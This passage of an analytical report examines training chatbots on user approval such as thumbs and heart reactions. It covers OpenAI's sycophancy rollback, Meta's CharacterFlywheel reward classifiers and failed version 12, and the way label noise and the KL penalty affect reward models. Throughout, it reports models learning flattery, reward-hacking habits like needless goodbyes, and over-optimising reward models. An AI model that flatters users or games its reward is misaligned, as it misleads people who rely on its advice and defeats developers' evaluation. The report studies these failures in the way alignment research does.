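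According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counted it among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward arrived only in April, the March version must have learned its sycophancy from something else, and keeping thumbs out of training would have reduced the problem without removing it. The reporters also write that OpenAI's teams identified a "culprit" in the excessive weight given to exchanges that users had liked, which is a firmer conclusion than OpenAI gave in public.

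After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of those problems is only qualitative. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

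These rules apply only to releases, so the company can keep training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI still called the signal "often useful," reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That defends only the thumbs-down data, and training on that data alone would not solve the problem. If users press thumbs-down more often on frank criticism than on praise, a policy can avoid thumbs-down by praising them.

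### Meta's classifiers for thumbs and continued chats

*CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's developers openly optimise for engagement, so their decision not to train it directly for thumbs-up feedback is harder to dismiss as an objection in principle to pleasing users.

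Their main reward came from preference models, which are Bradley–Terry reward models fitted to trained annotators' choices. They also built classifiers to predict whether a user would respond to a reply with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down, heart or written feedback, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Each classifier took the character's description, the conversation and the reply as input, and was trained on yes-or-no labels with the same cross-entropy loss as Meta's heart model.

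The thumbs-up and continuation classifiers worked as measuring instruments. In a small study, their rankings of model versions closely matched the preference model's, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12. The developers still judged them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning because of four biases.

One problem is delayed feedback. Users tend to rate a chatbot's final answer but not the clarifying questions that led to it. A classifier trained on these ratings therefore favours long answers over questions, even when a question made the good answer possible. A policy trained on that classifier would learn to guess what the user wants instead of asking.

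Thumbs ratings also cluster at the ends of conversations, where thanks and wishes for a good night are common. The same pattern caused the goodbye habit in Meta's model trained on heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* compares this habit to ChatGPT's sycophancy, although saying goodbye at the wrong time is a different fault from giving false praise.

The other two biases come from the context of a reply. The ratio of likes to dislikes varies with the kind of request, so a classifier can use the kind of request to predict thumbs. The classifier also tends to rely too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns and too little on the latest reply.

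The last two biases look less dangerous than the first two. The developers trained only the final reply in a fixed conversation, and their later method, GRPO, compares several replies to the same prompt, so any bonus that a cheerful conversation adds to every candidate's score cancels out. The harm is indirect, because a classifier that has learned mostly about the setting has learned less about the replies. A policy can exploit the first two biases directly, because in any conversation it can choose between a question and an answer, or add a goodbye.

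### What went wrong in version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, was the project's clearest failure. The developers tested each public version for a week on randomly chosen users. They measured engagement breadth (the average share of the week's periods in which a user was active) and engagement depth (the average amount of activity among users who were active at all). They also measured how often a reward model scored the new version's replies above the previous version's, both in conversations with the public and in internal test conversations with contractors and specialists.

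| Version | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
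| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9%, with a 95% interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%. The developers concluded that reinforcement learning had overfitted the policy to the user conversations used to train the reward model, and had pushed it towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. A second reward model, which was trained on the same preference data but evaluates both replies together, did not reveal the problem. It also preferred version 12 on user traffic, 66.8% of the time.

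The team then set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning sign. *CharacterFlywheel* describes versions 13 to 15 as keeping to these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% and brought the largest gain in breadth of any version. A strict ceiling would have blocked it, along with version 11, which reached 66.5% and was also among the best.

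The internal win rate looks like the better warning sign. It was about 50% or lower for versions 8, 12 and 15, which also had the three smallest changes in breadth. Eight versions are too few to establish a rule, but a check against conversations from a different source seems more useful than a fixed limit on the score.

Critics of thumbs should be careful about citing version 12, because the developers never state in their published account that the thumbs models helped to train it. The reward models behind the win rates learned from annotators' choices. Thumbs may have played some part, since the developers describe their reward in general as a combination of the preference model and the models of user behaviour, and they list the "failure of the V12 experiment" among their reasons for not using the user behaviour models directly in reinforcement learning. But elsewhere they write that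 the preference model's scores guided reinforcement learning, and they attribute version 12's failure to overfitting to user traffic.

Version 12 shows that a policy can over-optimise a reward model even when the labels come from trained and supervised people. Over-optimisation is therefore a weaker reason to object to users' approval in particular. But thumbs are still risky to train on, because over-optimisation may start sooner when the labels are noisier. In MusicRL, the policy over-optimised the reward trained on users' choices several times faster than it did the two automatic scores.

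### Why selecting replies seemed safer

*CharacterFlywheel* uses the thumbs-up and continuation classifiers only for rejection sampling, where they supply additional scores when the reward model ranks candidate replies. The best reply joins the fine-tuning data only if it clears a set threshold. The paper reports that this restriction kept win rates below 70%.

A simple calculation shows why selection is gentler. Suppose 1% of a model's replies contain an unnecessary goodbye, and the scorer always prefers such a reply. With four candidates, the chance that at least one contains a goodbye is

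1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%.

Choosing one of k candidates can make any kind of reply at most k times as common in the selected data as in the model's usual output. A single round of reinforcement learning has no such limit, because training can keep making a high-scoring kind of reply more common as long as the reward outweighs the penalty for drifting from the original model.

The protection weakens if the company repeats the process. If the policy learns to reproduce the selected replies exactly and the team again selects from four, the share of replies with a goodbye rises from 3.9% to 15% in the second round, 47% in the third and 92% in the fourth. This is a worst case, because real scorers don't rate a goodbye highest every time. But Han and colleagues also repeatedly selected from four candidates, and their model still learned to say goodbye.

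Adding candidates has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, uses the number of candidates as a measure of optimisation pressure. With more candidates, the winning score is more extreme, and errors in the reward model do the most harm at the extremes. The safety of Meta's approach therefore depends on using few candidates and few rounds, and on including other scores in the ranking.

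Selected replies can also carry a habit into later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case involving a reward for style, not thumbs feedback. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to adopt a "Nerdy" personality for users who selected it, and the reward for this personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored replies with these words higher than replies to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per reply as in the rest.

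OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the model's mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's outputs then went into the fine-tuning data for later models. GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

Goblins are harmless, but flattery could spread in the same way. The goblin case also casts doubt on a precaution at Meta, where Han and colleagues gave the heart reward its own set of ordinary user messages. The policy earns that reward only on those messages, but what it learns from them can still affect its responses to other prompts.

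### The reply from those who use small weights

Developers who train on approval can answer that every reward is an imperfect measure of what they want. Annotators have biases too, as OpenAI found when its contractors favoured long summaries. On this view, a company should treat approval like any other useful but flawed signal, giving it a small weight, balancing it with other rewards and watching for side effects.

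The best evidence for this is Han and colleagues' moderate model, which had a weight of 0.1 on hearts and gained hearts with little loss of helpfulness. They also found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, while hearts conflicted with safety. Before training, they made sure that the heart model's scores had little correlation with length, to prevent one familiar exploit. They concede that "friendliness hacks" set a hard limit on how far they can optimise for hearts, and that completely removing such behaviour is an unsolved problem.

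Whether a small weight is safe depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose, in another invented example, that a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary reward and gains 2 points on the approval reward. If approval makes up a share w of the total, the net gain from flattery is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1,

which is negative when w is below one third. At w = 0.2, flattery loses 0.4 points and training discourages it. Now suppose engineers are considering three unrelated changes, each of which would raise approval's effective share by 0.05. Any one of them leaves w at 0.25, and flattery still doesn't pay. All three together bring w to 0.35, and training starts to reward flattery. Engineers who tested the changes separately would have found nothing wrong.

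This resembles OpenAI's account of the April update, although the company has published no weights. It supports using small weights, since flattery increases the reward only when the weight is above a threshold. But it also means that a weight safe in one version may not be safe in the next.

The threshold exists only because the primary reward penalises flattery. If another habit earns approval and no other reward penalises it, training favours that habit at any approval weight above zero. That would explain why goodbyes became more common in the responses of Meta's model even at a weight of 0.1, since the helpfulness model did not score responses to the prompts used to train for heart reactions. The opponents' argument is therefore strongest for habits that no other reward covers.

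Those are also the habits engineers are least likely to look for. Han and colleagues point out that users, not researchers, determine what the heart reward favours, which makes it harder to work out what the policy is learning. They relied on an automatic sentiment measure and their own reading of replies, which they admit misses finer changes and doesn't scale.

Much then depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Meta's moderate model mainly became more cheerful, and a company can reverse that if people tire of it. Flattery that encourages someone to act on a bad plan can do harm before anyone notices. After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A small approval reward is easier to defend for a chatbot's tone than for its advice, but the same policy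 produces both, and the goblin example suggests that they are hard to separate.

### What companies disclose about thumbs

In their 2026 policies, the largest chatbot companies reserve broad rights over users' feedback and say little about how they use it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains that further training on people's conversations improves ChatGPT, unless they opt out. OpenAI treats feedback as a separate choice. People who have opted out can still give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI then ties that feedback to the entire conversation.

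Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has similar terms for the chatbot Claude. Anthropic keeps a rated conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity before using it, and may use it to do research, study user behaviour or train models. By default, Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' data, but it may train on a chat that a user rates with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

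According to the August 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers, specially trained teams review feedback together with the related conversations. For chats in general, reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, and Google uses their suggestions to improve its models. If thumbs only guide reviewers to particular chats, this is close to what the opponents recommend, because a reviewer decides what the model should learn. But Google also reserves the right to use feedback to develop "machine-learning technologies," which could include a reward model. Google uses similar wording for thumbs, written comments and votes between outputs in *Feedback*, the policy for its developer tool AI Studio.

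None of these policies specifies whether thumbs ratings are used as a training reward. A company could follow its stated terms while training a model to maximise thumbs-up ratings, using the ratings to select examples for fine-tuning, or only passing the rated conversations to human reviewers, and the user would have no way of knowing which.

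## How much labelling error more data can overcome

Companies can collect millions of user ratings, and people often justify training on them by assuming that individual mistakes will cancel out. Purely random mistakes do cancel out, and a short calculation gives the number of extra labels needed to compensate for them.

### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a share p of users prefer clip A to clip B, and chance flips a share e of the recorded choices. A recorded choice favours A if the user preferred A and the label did not flip, or if the user preferred B and it did. The recorded share for A is therefore

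p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If 75% of users prefer A and 30% of labels flip at random, A gets 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 60% of the recorded choices, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 25 points to 10. Flipping a fraction e of labels multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, so the more popular option stays ahead as long as e is below one half. When e is one half, the recorded choices split evenly regardless of what users prefer.

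The chance error in a percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. The number needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². For a clip that 55% of users prefer, the table gives the number of labels needed to put its recorded share two standard errors above 50%.

| Labels flipped | Recorded share for the clip | Labels needed | Multiple of the error-free number |
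|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 400 | 1 |
| 10% | 54% | 625 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 53% | 1,111 | 2.78 |
| 30% | 52% | 2,500 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 51% | 10,000 | 25 |
| 45% | 50.5% | 40,000 | 100 |

Millions of ratings can make up for 30% of the labels being flipped. If 45% were flipped, a product would need a hundred times as many ratings as it would with no flipped labels, and even a popular product might not have that many for an unusual kind of request.

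If the developer knows the error rate e, the reward model's loss can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a pairwise version of the CleanRM correction that uses a single error rate. It fails at e = 0.5 because the labels then contain no information. Without a correction, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the observed 60% preference rate would rank the clips correctly but score them only 0.41 points apart, instead of the 1.10 points that correspond to the true rate of 75%.

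A single error rate is a simplification. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, which is why methods like CleanRM estimate a separate rate for each example. The requirement that e stay below one half also applies to each kind of comparison separately. Even if the average error rate is 20%, users might pick the wrong answer 60% of the time when it is confidently worded and the correct one is hesitantly worded. More data would then make the reward model more consistently score those wrong answers above the correct ones.

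### What 60% agreement can mean

If 60% of recorded choices favour clip A, the formula gives one equation with two unknowns, the share of users who prefer A and the share of labels that flipped. It could be that 60% of users prefer A and no labels flipped, that 75% prefer it and 30% flipped, or that everyone prefers it and 40% flipped. More choices of the same kind would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

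If everyone prefers clip A and the votes against it are careless mistakes, a policy that makes more clips like A will please everyone. If those votes are sincere, the same policy will disappoint 40% of users, and the company would do better to learn individual tastes. MusicRL's reward model matched 60% of users' choices, but that figure alone doesn't show which situation its developers faced.

A company could test whether users disagree because of taste or random labelling error by showing the same users the same pair again. If the disagreement is all taste, each user should repeat their choice. If everyone prefers A and 40% of labels flip at random, a user's two answers will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

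This test assumes that people have stable preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 paid participants to choose between pairs of chatbot replies and justify some of their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the reply they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the reply they had rejected.

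They may still have had real preferences when they chose. The justification page showed only one reply, so some participants may have forgotten which reply contained which wording, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. But if people remember their choices between unfamiliar texts this poorly, many may answer differently the second time even if they weren't careless the first time. When the choice is close, the difference between an error and a weak preference may not be clear.

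### Why majorities can be confidently wrong

Averaging is powerful when errors are independent. Suppose clip A really is better and each of 101 people has a 60% chance of saying so. The chance that most of them pick A is

Σ C(101, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

which is about 98%. A crowd of mediocre judges is therefore much more reliable than any one of them.

Now suppose the same 101 people compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the long one. The majority is right only about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for one person. Because most people share the same bias, collecting more votes makes the majority almost certain to choose the wrong answer. Coordinated false ratings do not average out either, because their errors are all in the same direction.

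Most pairs in a preference dataset receive only one vote, so the reward model averages votes across pairs that it treats as similar. If thousands of pairs contrast a steady beat with an unsteady one, the model can learn the average preference about steadiness from one vote per pair. It will learn the average preference about length just as efficiently. The averaging also needs votes from many different people, so thousands of votes from a few enthusiasts help less than the same number from many people.

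### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

To measure how labelling errors affect a trained policy, researchers need to know the correct labels. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's labels as correct. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversation. For each prompt, a 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight outputs, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers corrupted some of the labels before training the language model on the labelled pairs with DPO. They then used the same reward model to compare the trained model's outputs with those of the original model.

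Each additional 10 percentage points of label noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the original model more than half the time, but with completely random labels it did slightly worse than the original.

The sample-size rule predicts roughly this shape. Flipping 30% of the labels in a fixed dataset is like throwing away 84% of them, which training can tolerate if there were plenty to begin with. Flipping 45% is like throwing away 99%. Real preference data may be near the steep part of the curve. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' choices on one chatbot benchmark were wrong, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that most annotation has an error rate of 5% to 20%.

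Discarding pairs on which the judge was unsure, to remove bad labels, did nothing against purely random flips, because these are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It helped when errors were concentrated in close pairs, even at a threshold that removed more than half the data, but the strictest thresholds left too little to train on. The gains are optimistic because the filter used the perfect judge's own confidence, and a company with such a judge would not need noisy labels. Increasing the weight of the KL penalty did not generally offset the noise.

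*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,700 graded comparisons, in which annotators say how much better one reply is. Some of the labels were replaced with random ones. A random replacement does less harm than a flip because it is sometimes right by chance. Replacing a share r of the labels multiplies the lead by 1 − r, so the labels carry about (1 − r)² of their original information.

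| Labels replaced at random | Approximate worth in clean labels | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 56% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 6% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reward model still scored well above chance on both benchmarks when three quarters of its labels were replaced. Errors in the strength of a preference affected it even less. When the team moved every label one grade up or down at random, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, slightly higher than with clean labels, though the difference is presumably due to chance.

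Label errors can damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much, however. Wu swapped the better and worse reply in up to half of 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, then trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. But its average score gap between the better and worse reply had halved by the time 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's gap had halved by the time 33% were.

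Much of that is the shrinkage the formula predicts, and smaller gaps can still put replies in the right order. More worryingly, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and reply length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random errors had weakened the evidence about quality, so the model relied more on length, an easy cue. Random label errors can therefore bias the scores systematically, even when the errors have no direction.

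Wu then used the reward models to choose among as many as 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. According to the reward model trained on clean labels, the chosen replies improved less as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption they were no better than random picks. Every corrupted model still scored its chosen replies higher as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

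Which pairs are mislabelled also matters. When Wu reversed all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with its counterpart trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps produced 23% disagreement, and reversing a random 30% produced 20%. Gao and colleagues had found little difference between kinds of noise, but in their tests even the closest pairs kept at least an even chance of a correct label. Wu reversed every close pair, which taught the model a consistent mistake. Consistency can't fully explain the harm, because reversing every pair with a large gap was just as consistent and did less damage. Wu suggests that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. Users with little reason to prefer either output may choose the longer one or the first one they see, so their consistent errors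 are probably on close pairs too.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in simulations, heavier noise led to worse decisions on a clean test set and more variation between runs.

An alternative to collecting more labels is to collect a different kind. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback for agents learning tasks such as making a virtual robot run. As they added noise, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions, which assigned a value to a group of similar situations. The researchers computed each description by averaging over such a group, so some of the averaging was done before they added noise. Real people might find such descriptions much harder to give than a thumbs-up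 or thumbs-down.

### How reward models improve with more data

The flip rule gives the number of labels needed to settle one question of preference. A reward model has to settle a great many at once, and the returns to more data turn out to diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive and test a rule for how much a policy can gain from M comparisons. If nothing else limits training, the gain grows roughly as

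√(log M).

If output quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 outputs is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. A hundred times as many candidates therefore brings much less than a hundred times the improvement. Comparisons help identify the good outputs, so collecting more comparisons also brings diminishing returns.

The researchers tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for the user. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices, used each to select from up to 8,192 replies, and recorded the highest average true quality it reached. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and still explained about 95% when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than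 the slow growth.

By this rule, increasing the data from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would yield about nine tenths as much improvement as increasing it from 30,000 to 300,000. This is one answer to the question MusicRL left open, but only if music listeners resemble the simulated user. The rule also helps explain why random errors seem to do so little harm in large datasets. Randomly flipping 30% of labels is like dividing the data by 6.25, which does less harm than a tenfold reduction. Chai Research's data on continued conversations followed a similar pattern, with a roughly constant gain for each tenfold increase.

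The team added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Some of the improvement must have come from the wider range of prompts, so ten times as many ratings from people who all ask for similar things might help less than the curve suggests. The simulated user also had one consistent taste, unlike a real population.

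Votes on public forums offer a test with real people and far more data. Askell and colleagues had tried training on them in 2021, but had only 5,000 human comparisons for the next stage of training. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the winner. Each label could therefore combine many people's opinions, unlike a trophy from one listener. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the benefit of more data depended on the test:

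- On answers with planted errors or other hidden flaws, performance improved steadily with more data at every model size.
- On questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved consistently, while the smallest did not improve on any of the tests.
- On subjective preferences, including votes by users of a chatbot-comparison site, more data did not help at any size.

Wang and colleagues think style partly explains the last result, which is discouraging for a company that wants to predict its users' choices. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, and on 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The second figure then rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so the model was learning to rely less on length. But users of the comparison site tend to favour long, heavily formatted replies, so a model that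 ignores style agrees with them less. Adjusting for style made the largest model look better than the middle one, but more training data still did not help, and the researchers consider this unexplained.

The forum votes were more useful as a first stage of training. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, the 72-billion-parameter model matched 66.7% of the users' votes, compared with 64.8% for a model that had skipped the forum stage. With about 800,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, the figures were 68.9% and 68.1%. A large amount of one kind of data can partly make up for a shortage of another, but with the larger fine-tuning set, the type of data mattered more than the millions of extra votes.

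The source of the pairs matters a great deal, even when the number of pairs is the same. Reward models of the same size, each trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum, scored 84% on RewardBench with pairs from StackExchange, 77% with pairs from Reddit and 69% with pairs from Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone did almost as well as pairs from the whole network.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. People checked quality and guided the language models that did most of the judging. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one on average across seven benchmarks. The comparison can't separate the benefit of curation from that of volume, but it shows how much a small model can gain from better data.

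Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, offer a theory of why some datasets can teach a reward model much more than others of the same size. A reward model learns faster when the outputs it compares differ clearly in quality and when the comparisons cover the distinctions it will later have to make. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several public datasets and tested them on general instructions. Models trained on pairs from the same general dataset as the test reached 82% accuracy, and those trained on pairs from Anthropic's dataset, which includes many comparisons about safety, reached 74%.

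No amount of data removes the error that arises when users' choices don't fit the model. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per output explains every choice, but real choices may not fit this assumption. Even randomly flipped labels break it slightly. If users prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that they prefer A to C 90% of the time. When 30% of labels are flipped, the recorded figures become 60%, 60% and 66%, but the model would imply 69% for A over C. In a simulation with choices that violated the model more seriously, increasing the data from 128 comparisons to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted preferences from 10.2 percentage points to 6.6. When the choices fit the model, the error fell from 6.9 points to 2.8.

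### What a noisy test conceals

Developers usually test a reward model on choices that they have held back from training, and those labels contain errors too. If the reward model is truly right a share a of the time, and a share e of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is

e + (1 − 2e)a,

which is the same formula as before. At 30% flips, a perfect reward model would score 70%, and one that was right 75% of the time would score 60%. An improvement of 10 points would appear as only 4. A low score on users' choices can therefore understate what the reward model has learned. But this holds only if the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the reward model and the test users both favour long answers, the test will count the shared mistake as a success and overstate its accuracy.

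*CharacterFlywheel* reports an experiment on this that used labels from annotators rather than users' thumbs or hearts. Three annotators independently compared the same pairs of replies drawn from user conversations, and the team built three training sets from their choices. One kept only the pairs on which all three agreed, another kept every choice, including contradictory ones, and the third kept one randomly chosen label for each pair. The team tested two types of reward model, one that scores each reply separately and one that reads both replies together.

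| Training labels | Separate scores, tested on single labels | Separate scores, tested on unanimous labels | Joint reading, tested on single labels | Joint reading, tested on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Every choice | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random choice per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

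The model that scores replies separately seemed to gain almost nothing from training when the team tested it on single labels, but it improved by about 4 points on unanimous labels. Scores are higher on unanimous labels partly because those pairs are easier, but the team would have missed most of the improvement if it had tested only on the noisier single labels.

The training sets, however, performed almost identically. The reward models learned about as much from single, sometimes contradictory labels as from unanimous ones. The flip rule helps explain why. Suppose each annotator is wrong 30% of the time at random, and a company can pay for 300 judgements. If three people judge each of 100 pairs, they will agree on about 37, and 7% of those unanimous labels will be wrong. By the rule, these 37 labels are worth about 27 error-free ones. If the company instead collects one judgement on each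 of 300 different pairs, those labels are worth about 48 error-free ones. Money for repeated judgements is better spent on the test set, where a few reliable labels can reveal progress that would be missed with thousands of noisy ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* cautions that it studied how engaging replies were, which is a matter of taste, and that factual accuracy may need stricter agreement. Its annotators also followed guidelines, so their disagreements were probably milder than those among users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down for their own reasons.

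### Old comparisons and new replies

The flip rule assumes that every label helps to answer the same question, which can stop being true within weeks in a product that keeps changing. *CharacterFlywheel* trained a series of reward models, each on all the annotators' comparisons collected up to a given date, and tested each one on later batches. In the "recorded" comparisons, annotators judged replies in existing conversations. In the "live" ones, they chatted with the character themselves and judged its replies as they went.

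| Training data up to | Recorded: latest batch in training | Recorded: next batch | Live: latest batch in training | Live: next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

On live conversations only about a month newer than its training data, the reward model was often only slightly more accurate than chance. After the developers added the December batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose from 61.9% to 74.2% for recorded conversations and from 54.6% to 66.9% for live ones. If the test pairs were separate from the training pairs, the new labels must have contained a pattern that the model had not learned from the older ones, so random errors in the new labels can't explain the earlier low accuracy.

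The developers had kept their guidelines largely unchanged, so the instructions are an unlikely cause. They suggest that live conversations vary more from batch to batch. The chat models had also changed, and the reward models may have learned to recognise the habits of particular versions instead of what makes a reply engaging in general.

The December reward model was as accurate as the September model on September's comparisons, or slightly more accurate, so the older labels had not become harmful. But three months of accumulated comparisons did little to improve a reward model's accuracy on the next month's replies. This supports the MusicRL team's suggestion of collecting new choices from the model being trained. It also means that the ratings a company can gather after each release may matter more for judging a new model than the size of its archive.

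## Whether a penalty for leaving the reference policy limits the damage

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy near outputs that the reward model can score reliably. The penalty measures only how far the policy has moved, not whether the move was an improvement, so its usefulness depends on the kinds of error in the reward model.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

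Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, and define a new policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Rewriting r(y) in terms of π* turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum. It multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

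Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering reply 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that reply 2 points above all the others. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by exp(2/β), where β is the weight on the penalty.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering replies | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
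| 0.5 | 55 | 36% | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 97% | 4.3 |

Only the ratio of the score gap to β matters, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. As Halpern and colleagues warn, a weak penalty can turn errors that look minor in the reward model into large errors in the policy.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. MusicRL's weighting corresponds to a β of about 0.001. At that value, a one-point advantage would multiply a clip's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so in practice only early stopping limited MusicRL's over-optimisation.

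The penalty is also small for habits that stay fairly uncommon, because it averages over all replies. The rise in "bye" with Meta's aggressive model, from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies, can add as little as 0.017 nats (natural-log units) to the KL divergence. Picking the best of four replies adds 0.64 nats by the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of candidates. A penalty strong enough to prevent the goodbyes would have prevented most useful changes too.

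### How label errors interact with β

Take the earlier example in which 75% of users prefer A to B, and randomly flipping 30% of labels shrinks the score gap from 1.10 to 0.41. If A and B are replies that the reference policy gives equally often, the optimal policy gives A this often:

| β | No label errors | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 84% |

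When β is 1, the policy reproduces the recorded split between the two replies, and at lower values it favors the majority reply more than the recorded split does. The flips act like a stronger penalty, equivalent in this example to multiplying β by 2.7. The factor is about 2.5 for a 55% preference and 3.3 for a 90% preference, so the flips weaken strong preferences the most.

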